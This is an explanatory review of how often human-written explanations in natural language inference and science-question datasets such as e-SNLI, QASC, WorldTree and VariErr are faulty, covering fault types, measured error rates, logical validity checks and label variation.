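# Errors in human-written explanations used to train language models: how common they are, whether models learn them, and how to find them

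## What is a human-written explanation, and what can be wrong with one?

In machine learning, a human-written explanation is a short, free-form text in which a person says why an example in a dataset has its label. The label is the recorded answer for that example, which may be a category such as "entailment", one option of a multiple-choice question, or whichever of two chatbot responses a judge preferred. Most datasets contain only labels. Some add explanations, in a few cases hundreds of thousands of them, because a reason should teach a model more than an answer alone. But people who write explanations in bulk make mistakes, such as stating something false, arguing for a label other than the recorded one, or writing a sentence that gives no reason at all. Ordinary training uses good and bad explanations alike as text for the model to imitate.

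Papers also call these texts rationales or justifications, and no single definition is standard. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, use a practical definition of an explanation as whatever one collects by asking a person, "Why does data point x have label y?" Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets, distinguish free text from highlights, where an annotator only marks words in the input, and from structured explanations, which a writer assembles under set rules, for instance as a chain of facts. Free text can include knowledge that the input lacks, but its quality is hard to control.

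### The man and the truck

Many of the experiments on explanations use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how a first sentence, the premise, relates to a second, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it does neither. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs.

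One published example has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", and the recorded label "entailment". A crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online) explained the label: "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

Several people wrote those few lines. As *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) describes, SNLI took its premises from photo captions. Other workers, who did not see the photos, then wrote the hypotheses by producing one new caption that was "definitely" true, one that "might be" true and one that was "definitely" false. Finally, the e-SNLI workers saw the two sentences and the label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. They were therefore justifying a label that someone else had chosen.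 Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that when the writer doubts the label, the explanation may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 workers and could not read every explanation as it arrived, so their web form checked submissions automatically. It rejected explanations of fewer than three words or word-pieces and copies of the premise or hypothesis. It also enforced rules about highlighting, such as requiring at least one highlighted word in each sentence for a contradiction. Such rules block junk submissions but cannot catch a fluent sentence that is false.

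### Who writes explanations, and what for

Crowdworkers produce most human-written explanations. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) puts the crowdsourced share of free-text explanation datasets at more than 70%. The review by Wiegreffe and Marasović also lists datasets from other sources. The researchers behind one dataset wrote explanations for 363 science exam questions, and students and researchers together wrote those for a commonsense task with 2,021 examples. Experts built the 5,100 structured explanations in WorldTree V2, which also covers science exams. LIAR-PLUS takes its explanations from the concluding paragraphs of published fact-checks. Datasets written by people who know the task well tend to have hundreds or a few thousand examples, while the very large ones come mostly from crowdworkers.

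Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for human-written explanations. Researchers can use them as an extra training signal, in the hope that a model will predict labels better. They can also use them to teach a model to explain its own answers, and as references for scoring the explanations a model writes.

The damage a faulty explanation does depends on how it is used. As a reference, it lowers the score of a model that wrote a better one. Even with sound references, a score that only measures resemblance is a poor test of whether an explanation is correct. Camburu and colleagues compared their model's explanations with human ones using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. The model scored 22.40, about the same as the 22.51 for a third human explanation compared with the other two. They then read the model's explanations for the first 100 test examples. Among the 80 where it had predicted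 the right label, 34.68% of the explanations were correct.

An explanation can differ from the reference explanation and still be correct. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted the explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI examples into eight types of reasoning, such as reliance on word meaning or on everyday facts. Each example had three human explanations of the same label, and in 613 of the examples, the three explanations used more than one type of reasoning.

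### Three ways to train on an explanation

In this section, *x* is the input, *y* is the label and *r* is the explanation. Researchers arrange the three in different orders, and the order determines what an error in *r* can affect.

**Label, then explanation**: *x* → (*y*, *r*). The model commits to an answer and then justifies it. Camburu and colleagues built this version by attaching a text generator to a standard NLI classifier. Training minimised a weighted sum of two losses, that is, two measures of error:

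total loss = α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × (explanation loss)

The weight α keeps the explanation loss, which is summed over many words, from dwarfing the label loss. With α = 0.6, test accuracy was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same classifier without explanations, so the explanations made almost no difference to accuracy. The model gives its answer before its explanation, so a bad explanation cannot change that answer. A bad explanation in the training data can still affect the model, because both losses adjust shared parts of the network.

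In the **explanation-then-label** order (*x* → *r* → *y*), the model writes the explanation before giving the label. In the e-SNLI version, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network predicted the label from that explanation alone, so the second network had nothing else to go on if the explanation was wrong. Accuracy fell to 81.59% with one design of the explanation writer and 81.71% with another. Current language models usually write the explanation and label as one continuous text with the input still available, which gives them some chance of ignoring a bad explanation.

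When the explanation is an extra input, (*x*, *r*) → *y*, the model receives the question *x* and the explanation *r* and predicts only the label *y*. Hase and Bansal point out that somebody has to write an explanation for each new example when the model is in use, and that this text may reveal the answer. If it does, the researchers have paid a person to label the data and may mistake the result for a better model.

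Long explanations can also harm a model even when they contain no errors. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained Qwen1.5 chat models on Chinese language-understanding tasks. The smallest model averaged 73.39 over five tasks when it learned from labels only. Its average dropped to 68.09 with the explanation after the label, and to 61.25 with the explanation first. They attribute the drop to the usual loss, which is an average over all words. A label is a word or two and an explanation is much longer, so the label contributes little to the loss. When they computed the two losses separately and added them, the score rose to 77.03. A language model wrote these explanations, so the result is not evidence about human mistakes, but anyone who blames bad explanations for a drop in accuracy needs to rule out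 this cause first.

Error propagation occurs when faults in the training explanations reappear in the trained model's explanations or make its answers worse.

### Seven faults

The table gives one faulty explanation of each kind for the truck example. All seven are invented, and the label to explain is always entailment.

| Fault | Definition | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | It makes a claim that is untrue of the world or of the example | "A pickup truck is no higher than a man's knee, so he cannot lean over it without touching it." |
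| Label contradiction | It supports a different label from the recorded one | "A man can lean over a truck without touching it, so the hypothesis may or may not be true." |
| Irrelevance | It has no bearing on the label | "An orange vest makes a man easy to see." |
| Vacuity | It only restates the example or asserts the label | "The man is touching a truck because the premise shows that he is." |
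| Missing step | It leaves out something that the argument needs | "A pickup truck is a truck." |
| Invalid inference | It draws a conclusion that its reasons do not support | "People who touch a truck often lean over it. This man leans over one, so he is touching it." |
| Leakage | It gives away the answer, so that a model can read it off without reasoning | "Leaning over a truck brings his arms to rest on it, so the answer is entailment." |

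The categories in these rows can overlap. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers judge the reasoning that models write, stresses that one step can fail several criteria at once. Its example is the claim that Einstein died in 1965. If the source text gives the year as 1955, the claim contradicts the source. If earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the claim is also a bad inference. A checker that only compares statements with a source would catch the contradiction but could miss the bad inference.

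The sentence in the table's label contradiction example is true, since a man can lean over a truck without touching it. It is an error because it conflicts with the recorded label, though a reader could reasonably suspect the label instead. Researchers call it label variation when annotators choose different labels for the same example, each for a defensible reason.

Researchers disagree about what to call a missing step. For Lee and Hockenmaier, leaving out a step makes the next one incoherent but not invalid, as long as a reader could still derive it from what came before. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, are stricter. They translate the premise and explanation into formal logic and check whether the conclusion follows. They count an argument that lacks a premise as invalid, but put it in a milder class,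 "missing plausible premise", if adding one reasonable premise would make it valid. Their other classes are valid arguments, valid arguments with redundant premises, logical errors (such as confusing "some" with "all" or reversing the direction of an implication) and cases with no discernible argument. The constructed invalid inference above reverses an implication, since leaning does not prove touching just because touching often goes with leaning.

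Vacuity and leakage look alike and often occur together. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) separates them using the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The useful explanation says that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The vacuous one rephrases the question and its answer as a statement. The leaky one says that the answer is "True". Another version adds that sentence to the useful explanation, so it leaks the answer but still contains a reason. Testing whether an explanation helps someone guess the label is therefore not enough. *REV* (2022) distinguishes predicting the label from adding new information to justify it.

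Whether leakage is a fault depends on how the explanation is used. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) discusses a question about which Spanish-speaking North American country one can get a great cup of coffee in. The explanation says that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. Anyone who sees this explanation and the answer options can pick "mexico" without reading the question. That is fine for a human reader, since an explanation is supposed to lead to the answer, but a model that receives the explanation as input learns to copy the answer from it.

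By this measure, nearly all e-SNLI explanations leak the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, with 96.83% accuracy. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, got 97.67% with a newer model, and adding the premise and hypothesis to its input raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Phrasing alone can reveal the label. For example, explanations of the form "just because … doesn't mean …" go with neutral pairs. Leakage is not a good reason to call 97% of the dataset defective, and error rates for e-SNLI do not normally count it as an error.

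### One explanation, several verdicts

Most readers would accept the crowdworker's explanation about the truck, because people who lean over trucks usually rest on them. Valentino and colleagues print the same example beside the question of whether the answer logically follows, and on a strict reading it is doubtful that it does.

Call the man *a* and the pickup truck *b*. In their method the sentences of the explanation count as additional premises, which gives:

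- from the premise: *a* is a man, *b* is a pickup truck, *a* leans over *b*
- from the explanation: if *a* leans over *b*, then *a* touches *b*
- to prove: some man touches some truck

The first two lines imply that *a* touches *b*, but not that *b* is a truck, because formal logic treats "pickup truck" and "truck" as unrelated terms until a statement connects them. Adding "every pickup truck is a truck" completes the proof. An explanation is logically valid if, together with the premise, it strictly implies the conclusion. This one is invalid because it leaves out that fact, even though any reader would know it.

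A valid argument can also have a false premise. The repaired argument depends on the premise that leaning over the truck implies touching it, which is false as a strict rule because a mechanic can lean over an open engine with his hands behind his back.

A third complaint is that some explanations are uninformative. Camburu and colleagues took this view of explanations of the form "[entire premise] implies [entire hypothesis]", and used a list of such templates to find explanations that needed rewriting. The truck explanation follows that template with a few words removed, yet their paper presents it as an example from the dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović doubt that every explanation that fits a template is uninformative, since reasons in NLI naturally fall into a few patterns. That seems right, but the truck explanation is borderline because it links leaning to touching without explaining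 why the link holds.

Valentino and colleagues give an example of a valid, non-redundant explanation. The premise is that a woman is playing the violin, the hypothesis is that she is playing an instrument, and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument." The explanation is true, it adds the one fact that the argument needs, and the conclusion follows.

Whether readers accept an explanation only weakly predicts whether it meets the stricter standards. Wiegreffe and colleagues had raters score explanations from the language model GPT-3 and from crowdworkers on several qualities and say whether each was acceptable overall. Acceptability had a rank correlation of 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the label, 0.17 with factual accuracy and 0.05 with new information, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Raters were therefore about as likely to accept an explanation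 that added no new information as one that did.

An error rate, the share of explanations that a judge finds faulty, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge's standard. For example, Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 e-SNLI explanations and reported an error rate of 9.62%. They counted partial and uninformative explanations as faulty but did not require formal proof.

The measured accuracy of a tool that searches for errors also depends on what the judges count as an error. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 explanations are faulty and that an automatic check flags 80, of which 60 are faulty. Its precision, the share of flagged explanations that are faulty, is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of faulty explanations that it flags, is 60/100, or 60%. If the judges switch to strict logical validity and find 400 faulty explanations, including all 80 that were flagged, the same check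 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

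## How often are explanations in natural language inference datasets wrong?

The two most detailed hand checks of e-SNLI found 9.62% and 37.25% of explanations faulty. Most of the gap arises because the second check covered only entailment pairs, which are the hardest to explain, and required each explanation to complete a formal proof.

### Collecting e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues gave workers different instructions for different labels. For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that did not appear in the premise. For a neutral or contradictory pair, one good reason was enough, because a single unsupported or conflicting detail determines the label. The researchers also wanted explanations that make sense on their own, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women."

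The highlighting rules on the web form pushed workers in the same direction. For an entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word of the premise. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu (2020) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, that the form had this restriction because workers tended to look for details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, instead of the reverse. A hypothesis can omit half of the premise and still follow from it. The form also required explanations to include some words that the worker had not highlighted, since a reason has to connect the important words, not just list them.

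Each training pair received one explanation, and each validation and test pair received three, so nearly all the text that models learn from has no second explanation to compare it with. The original paper gives an average of 860 explanations per worker and the thesis gives 86, but only the lower figure fits the size of the dataset. With an average of 86 and a standard deviation of 403, at least one worker must have written nearly 2,000 explanations, so one person's bad habit could recur many times.

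### The 9.62% figure

Camburu and colleagues graded their 1,000 randomly chosen explanations from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct). An entailment explanation that gave *k* of the *n* reasons a pair needed scored *k*/*n*. For the premise "A woman is walking her dog in the park" and the hypothesis "A person is in the park", a full explanation says that a woman is a person and that walking in the park implies being in the park. An explanation that gave only the first of these reasons would score 1/2.

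By label, the error rate was 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. Because of the partial credit, these figures and the overall 9.62% are best read as the average credit lost:

error rate = average of (1 − score)

On that reading, more than 9.62% of explanations have something wrong, because an explanation that gives only one of two reasons counts as half an error.

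The overall error rate of 9.62% does not match the rates for the three labels. SNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label, so the overall rate should be close to the average of the three, which is 12.1%. For it to be 9.62%, entailment pairs would have to make up about 12% of the sample if the other two labels were equally common, and at most 19% under any mix. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from a balanced dataset would almost never be that uneven. Camburu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the three rates are right, about 12% is the better estimate for the whole dataset.

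Sampling error is modest by comparison. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a sample reasonably well. For a rate of 9.62% in a sample of 1,000, the interval is 7.9% to 11.6% (this and later intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples). If each label made up a third of the sample, the interval is 15.6% to 24.1% for entailment alone and roughly 10% to 14% for the balanced average of 12.1%.

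It is also unclear whether the explanations were graded before or after workers rewrote the template-like ones, which made up 11% of the data. The paper by Camburu and colleagues describes the grading first, and Wiegreffe and Marasović list the steps in the same order. But the paper also calls the error rates "final counts", and Camburu's thesis describes the rewriting first.

The thesis's order, with the grading after the template search, fits the error rate better. The grading treated template-like explanations as wrong, so if 11% of the dataset had still been template-like, those explanations alone should have produced an error rate of about 11%, which is higher than the 9.62% found, even without any false statements or missing reasons. This is not conclusive, because a sample of 1,000 can be off by a point or two, and the template search may have caught some explanations that a grader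 would have passed. If the grading did come first, the released dataset is probably somewhat better than 9.62% suggests.

Another weakness is that Camburu, who built the dataset, seems to have graded it alone. She describes the grading in the first person in her thesis and reports no second grader, so there is no measure of how often someone else would have agreed with her.

Explanations of entailment were wrong most often, for two reasons. Workers had an incentive to write little, so they often gave one reason where a pair needed several. Also, in many entailment pairs the hypothesis is almost a subset of the premise. If a man in a red hat is smoking, then a man is smoking. That leaves little to explain, and workers often just repeated the sentence. Camburu concedes in the thesis that "strictly speaking" this is not an error when there is nothing to explain, but she counted it as one because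 a worker could still have phrased it as an argument. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (2021), raters also found human explanations of entailment less plausible than those of the other two labels.

Outside raters rejected a larger share of explanations. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, asked crowdworkers whether each of 100 e-SNLI explanations supported its label. Five people rated each explanation, and every batch of ten included a question with a known answer to catch careless raters. A majority approved 78 of the 100, for an error rate of 22% (interval 15.0% to 31.1%). Even the low end of that interval is above 12.1%. One possible reason is that a majority vote gives no partial credit to an explanation that makes only half the argument.

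### Translating explanations into logic

Valentino and colleagues applied their logical check, Explanation Entailment Verification, to e-SNLI and two datasets of multiple-choice science questions, QASC and WorldTree. Crowdworkers composed each QASC explanation from two facts in an existing collection. Experts built the WorldTree explanations, which average six sentences.

The method has three steps.

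1. **Define the problem.** The annotator sorts the text into premises and a conclusion. For an entailment pair, this works as in the truck example. For a multiple-choice question, the premises are any background sentences plus the explanation, and the conclusion is the question with the correct answer filled in.
2. **Formalise it.** The annotator translates every sentence into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if". Verbs become events with participants, so "x affects y" turns into "there is an event of affecting, with x as its agent and y as the thing affected".
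3. **Verify it.** The annotator checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and assigns exactly one of five classes.

Their worked example is a WorldTree question about bean plants. Changes in the environment affect all of the listed traits except one, and the correct answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Most people would accept that. In logic, the last fact says:

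if a trait is acquired, the environment affects it

Seed type is not acquired, so this rule says nothing about it. The argument needs the reverse:

if the environment affects a trait, the trait is acquired

Valentino and colleagues allow this second reading because everyday generalisations are vague about direction. Seed type is not acquired, so the environment does not affect it. But the question was about *changes* in the environment, so the proof also needs the premise that whenever a change in the environment affects a trait, the environment affects that trait. This premise is reasonable, so the example goes into the class "missing plausible premise".

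A stricter annotator could have put the bean explanation in the "logical error" class, because reversing an implication is one of the faults that define that class.

The results were as follows.

| Class | What it means | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | The conclusion follows and needs every premise | 31.37% | 17.65% | 12.24% |
| Valid, but redundant premises | The conclusion follows, but some premises are unnecessary or simply repeat it | 31.37% | 7.84% | 26.53% |
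| Missing plausible premise | One reasonable addition would make it valid | 17.65% | 21.57% | 38.78% |
| Logical error | It confuses "some" with "all" or "and" with "or", or reverses an implication | 9.80% | 17.65% | 6.12% |
| No discernible argument | It has no obvious repair and no simple error | 9.80% | 35.29% | 16.33% |
| **All invalid** | The last three classes together | **37.25%** | **74.51%** | **61.23%** |
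| 95% interval for all invalid | | 25.3–51.0% | 61.1–84.5% | 47.2–73.6% |

The percentages here come from the paper's results table, which does not always match the paper's text. For example, the text gives 62.74% as the share of invalid explanations in QASC, but in the table that is the share of valid explanations in e-SNLI.

The intervals are wide because the samples seem to have been about half the stated size. Valentino and colleagues say that they took 100 examples from each dataset, but the percentages they report are not all whole numbers, as they would be with 100 examples. The percentages fit samples of 51 for e-SNLI, 51 for QASC and 49 for WorldTree. The e-SNLI sample would then have 16, 16, 9, 5 and 5 explanations in the five classes, and each explanation would change a class's percentage by about two points.

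They conclude that most explanations in these datasets are invalid arguments, at 57.66% on average. Pooling the apparent counts gives 87 invalid explanations out of 151, with an interval of 49.6% to 65.2%, so it is likely but not certain that most are invalid. In e-SNLI, however, most of the sampled explanations were valid.

The annotators were all active researchers in language processing and computational semantics. Two of them classified a shared set of 20 examples and chose the same class 75% of the time for e-SNLI and 70% of the time for each of the other datasets. Some of their disagreements may have been between two kinds of invalid argument, which would not change the totals.

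The QASC failures look the most serious. For a question about which group of animals chordates belong to, the recorded answer is vertebrates, and the explanation is that both have a closed circulatory system. Sharing a feature does not make one group part of another, and Valentino and colleagues class this as a logical error. The recorded answer is also wrong, since vertebrates are one kind of chordate. The method would not catch that, because it assumes the answer is correct.

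Valentino and colleagues suspect that QASC's limit of two facts leaves many questions without enough material for an argument. WorldTree allows more facts, and it had the fewest logical errors but the most missing premises. They attribute the low number of errors to the ability of WorldTree's makers to check quality internally.

They also counted explanations that gave no reason to prefer the recorded answer when more than one option was plausible. Such an explanation can still be a valid argument for its answer. The share of such explanations was 26.53% in WorldTree and 49.02% in QASC, whose makers generated wrong options automatically to make the questions harder for models.

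### Why the two figures differ

Valentino and colleagues left out neutral and contradictory pairs, so their rate of 37.25% should be compared with the 19.55% that Camburu and colleagues found for entailment, not with a rate for all of e-SNLI.

That still leaves a gap of almost 18 points. Chance could explain part of it, but the intervals don't overlap, since the one for 37.25% starts at 25.3% and the one for 19.55% ends at about 24.1%. The two standards of correctness also differ, as each accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

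| An explanation that… | Camburu and colleagues | Valentino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| leaves out a fact that every reader knows | usually correct | invalid |
| gives one of two necessary reasons | half an error | invalid |
| only repeats the hypothesis | error | valid, but redundant |
| states a falsehood that would prove the hypothesis | error | valid |

The last row reflects that a valid argument can have a false premise, such as the rule that leaning over a truck implies touching it.

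Missing premises account for much of the gap, since they are the problem in 9 of the 19 invalid e-SNLI explanations. Counting those 9 as valid leaves 10 invalid explanations out of 51, or 19.6%, almost exactly the 19.55% from the earlier grading. The match is partly luck, because the confidence interval for 10 out of 51 is 11.0% to 32.5%, and the two groups of graders would not have failed the same explanations.

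The two studies are harder to reconcile on repetition. Valentino and colleagues put 31.37% of their e-SNLI sample in the redundant class, which they describe as cases where the explanation simply repeats the conclusion. In one example, the premise is that four people are bandaging a head wound, the hypothesis is that people are bandaging an injured head, and the explanation is "People are bandaging an injured head wound." If Camburu and colleagues had counted every explanation like that as an error, their entailment error rate would probably have been well above 19.55%. Either they accepted many of them, or the redundant class also includes explanations that give a real reason where the premise was already enough.

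An estimated one in five entailment explanations in e-SNLI is bad by ordinary standards, compared with fewer than one in ten for the other labels. If the explanations need to work as proofs, a quarter to a half of the entailment explanations will probably be unusable. If repetition is also unacceptable, only 16 of the 51 entailment explanations are usable.

Newer work has re-examined e-SNLI without producing a better estimate of its error rate. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) had language models translate 100 e-SNLI explanations for an automatic theorem prover. The prover verified between 13% and 41% of them at the first attempt, depending heavily on the model and method used for translation, so a failed proof may reflect a bad translation rather than a wrong explanation.

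*LiTEx* classifies explanations by type of reasoning and does not grade their correctness. For 78% of entailment pairs, the explanations used more than one type of reasoning, compared with 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. Two annotators who classified 201 other explanations agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.862, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People seem to agree more easily on what kind of reason an explanation gives than on whether that reason is sound.

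*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErrNLI, a separate set of about 500 NLI items. Four annotators judged their own and one another's explanations to distinguish errors from defensible differences.

### Replacing a sentence with a photograph

An explanation can also become wrong after someone has written it correctly. This happened on a large scale when researchers reused e-SNLI for images.

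SNLI's premises are photo captions. An earlier dataset, SNLI-VE, replaced each caption with its photo and kept the hypothesis and label. Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020), in *e-SNLI-VE*, found that this automatic replacement had produced many wrong labels. They corrected the class with the most errors and added human-written explanations. *e-ViL* (2021) introduced a separate, larger dataset, also called e-SNLI-VE, and measured how much replacing captions with photos had damaged the explanations. The rest of this section is about the larger dataset.

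A photo shows more than its caption mentions. One SNLI premise is "A man and woman getting married", with the hypothesis "A man and woman inside a church" and the label neutral. That label is right for the caption, and a worker could correctly explain that people also marry in other places. But other captions of the same photo mention sunlight and an open-air wedding, so the photo contradicts the hypothesis. When the photo is the premise, the label is wrong and the explanation supports a wrong answer.

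*e-ViL* checked 535 examples by hand and found that 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. After the merge, 36% of the explanations were rated incorrect, 22% correct but clearly not the best choice, and 42% correct and relevant. The interval for the incorrect share is about 32% to 40%, far above any estimate for e-SNLI as a whole.

Every explanation with a wrong label was counted as bad. Labels were wrong in 19.3% of the examples, which accounts for a little over half of the bad explanations. In the rest, the label was still correct after a photo replaced the caption, but the explanation no longer worked. This is clearest for entailment, where 9.7% of labels were wrong but 35.2% of explanations were bad. Many of these explanations discuss the wording of a caption that the viewer no longer sees. One is that "child" is a synonym for "young girl" and that "old man" rephrases "older man", which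 is reasonable when comparing two sentences but doesn't help someone looking at a photo of an accordion player.

The researchers cleaned the training set with four automatic filters:

- The first looked for false neutrals. An NLI model compared the hypothesis with all five captions of the photo, and the filter dropped a neutral pair if the captions together pointed strongly to another label.
- A keyword filter dropped explanations with terms such as "synonym", "rephrasing" or "another word for".
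- An uncertainty filter dropped pairs for which the model's verdict varied a lot between the five captions.
- A similarity filter dropped pairs whose original premise and hypothesis were nearly the same sentence, since their explanations tended to repeat both.

| Stage | Training examples | Wrong labels | Bad explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the merge | 529,505 | 19.3% | 35.7% |
| False neutrals removed | 481,479 | 13.0% | 31.3% |
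| Keyword filter | 459,353 | 13.4% | 28.0% |
| Uncertainty filter | 429,774 | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| Similarity filter | 401,717 | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The filters removed about 128,000 examples. If the shares in the hand-checked sample hold for the whole training set, roughly 88,000 of those had bad explanations and about 40,000 had acceptable ones, a precision of about 69%. The filters would have removed about 46% of all the bad explanations (their recall).

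Even these numbers may overstate how well the filters work, because the researchers tested them on the same 535 examples they had used to study the errors. On those examples, the first filter cut the rate of wrong neutral labels from 39% to 24%. On the validation set, where crowdworkers had relabelled the neutral pairs, the rate fell only to 30%.

For the validation and test sets, they paid people to write new labels and explanations for the neutral pairs. Out of 100 of these explanations, 17% had flaws. Outside raters also judged a sample of 300 explanations from the dataset, with 12 people rating each. When asked whether the explanation justified the answer, they chose "no" 10.3% of the time and "weak no" 6.9%, for a total of 17.2%. The same procedure gave 8.6% for VQA-X and 12.1% for VCR, two datasets whose explanations people wrote for images from the start.

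Some of the remaining apparent errors may be differences in judgment. When three of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the image pairs, all three chose the same label for only 54. They disagreed over whether a face looked sad, whether a sign was ugly, and how many people make a place "crowded".

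## When is a disputed explanation an error rather than another reading?

When two people label the same pair of sentences differently, both may have good reasons, which is called label variation, or one may have misread a word. The labels alone are not enough to tell which. Reading their explanations helps, and asking the writers later whether they still stand by them helps more.

### Explaining someone else's label

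e-SNLI workers had to explain labels that someone else had already chosen, so a worker who thought the man might lean over the truck without touching it still had to argue for entailment.

In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) call an explanation ecologically valid if the same person chose the label and explained it. They object that explaining a fixed label hides the other readings and may not reflect how anyone reached a decision. Fixed labels also complicate grading, because raters tend to mark down explanations of labels they disagree with.

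Their own dataset, LiveNLI, contains 122 pairs from MNLI, an NLI collection with more varied text than SNLI's photo captions. At least ten people labelled each pair and explained every label they chose, which produced 1,415 explanations. They could choose several labels but picked only one in 83% of responses, so most of the variation came from disagreement between people rather than individual uncertainty.

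In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is talking about winter. Another chose contradiction because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because the same person might complain about the heat in July. None of them misread the pair. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), the later version of the paper, reports 16 cases in which people gave very different reasons for the same label. In 28 of the 122 pairs, annotators disagreed about which part of the hypothesis was the main point.

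Whether an explanation is an error can depend on the question the annotator was answering. The LiveNLI researchers included 12 pairs on which all five original MNLI annotators agreed, planning to drop anyone who gave a different label. They abandoned the plan because the dissenters had legitimate reasons. In one pair, the premise is that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The original label was neutral, but one person chose entailment because museums usually attract crowds. That answer is reasonable because LiveNLI annotators were asked whether the hypothesis was "most likely" to be true, but it would be a mistake under SNLI's stricter standard of "definitely" true.

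Jiang and colleagues found few clear mistakes. In 6 responses, on 3 pairs, the explanations showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. These make up about 0.4% of the explanations. That figure is a minimum, because Jiang and colleagues do not describe a systematic search.

### Asking the writers again

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents VariErr, a dataset that adds a second round in which annotators judge their own explanations. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author.

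In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. After the researchers discarded 331 "I don't know" answers, 1,933 label-explanation pairs remained. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second round took place two months later. Each annotator saw all the labels and explanations for an item, including their own, in random order and without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The annotators gave 7,732 answers in total, of which 158 were "I don't know".

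Writers failed to endorse 221 of their own explanations, or 11.4%. Peers rejected 332, or 17.2%, where rejection means that fewer than two of the other three annotators approved. The paper's counts also give the rates for each label:

| Label | Explanations | Not endorsed by the writer | Rejected by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 554 | 87 (15.7%) | 108 (19.5%) |
| Neutral | 977 | 61 (6.2%) | 118 (12.1%) |
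| Contradiction | 402 | 73 (18.2%) | 106 (26.4%) |
| **All** | **1,933** | **221 (11.4%)** | **332 (17.2%)** |

The 221 include some "I don't know" answers. Chew and colleagues dropped these and had 1,907 self-judgments left, which suggests that there were about 26 such answers and that writers rejected about 195 explanations, or 10%.

One item contains an obvious error. The premise is that some people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, with the explanation "Both premise and hypothesis suggest that the speaker does not understand." Neither sentence mentions such a speaker, so the explanation probably belongs to another item. All four annotators, including the one who wrote the explanation,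 rejected it.

Another item is harder. The premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." The four annotators used all three labels:

| Label | Explanation | Writer's later verdict | Peers who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | "The maximum cost of newspaper preprints is not given in the context." | Yes | 3 of 3 |
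| Neutral | A similar point about how high the price may be | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | No | 2 of 3 |

The writer of the contradiction explanation rejected their own explanation, although two of the three peers accepted it. The writer seems to be right, since the premise gives a minimum price but no maximum.

### What counts as an error in VariErr

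Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if none of the people who chose it for that item still endorses their own explanation of it. By this rule, entailment and contradiction are both errors in the newspaper example, but only entailment is an error in the Jesuit example. One writer there answered "I don't know" about their own explanation for contradiction, but contradiction still counts as a valid label because three other writers endorsed theirs.

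This rule doesn't count peers' votes. A label can therefore remain valid because its writer stands by a poor explanation, even if everyone else rejects it. A label that the others accept can also become an error if its writer has second thoughts.

Before the second round, the 500 items had a total of 878 labels, counting each different label once per item. After it, 749 of those labels still had the support of at least one of their writers. The other 129 (14.7%) are errors under the rule.

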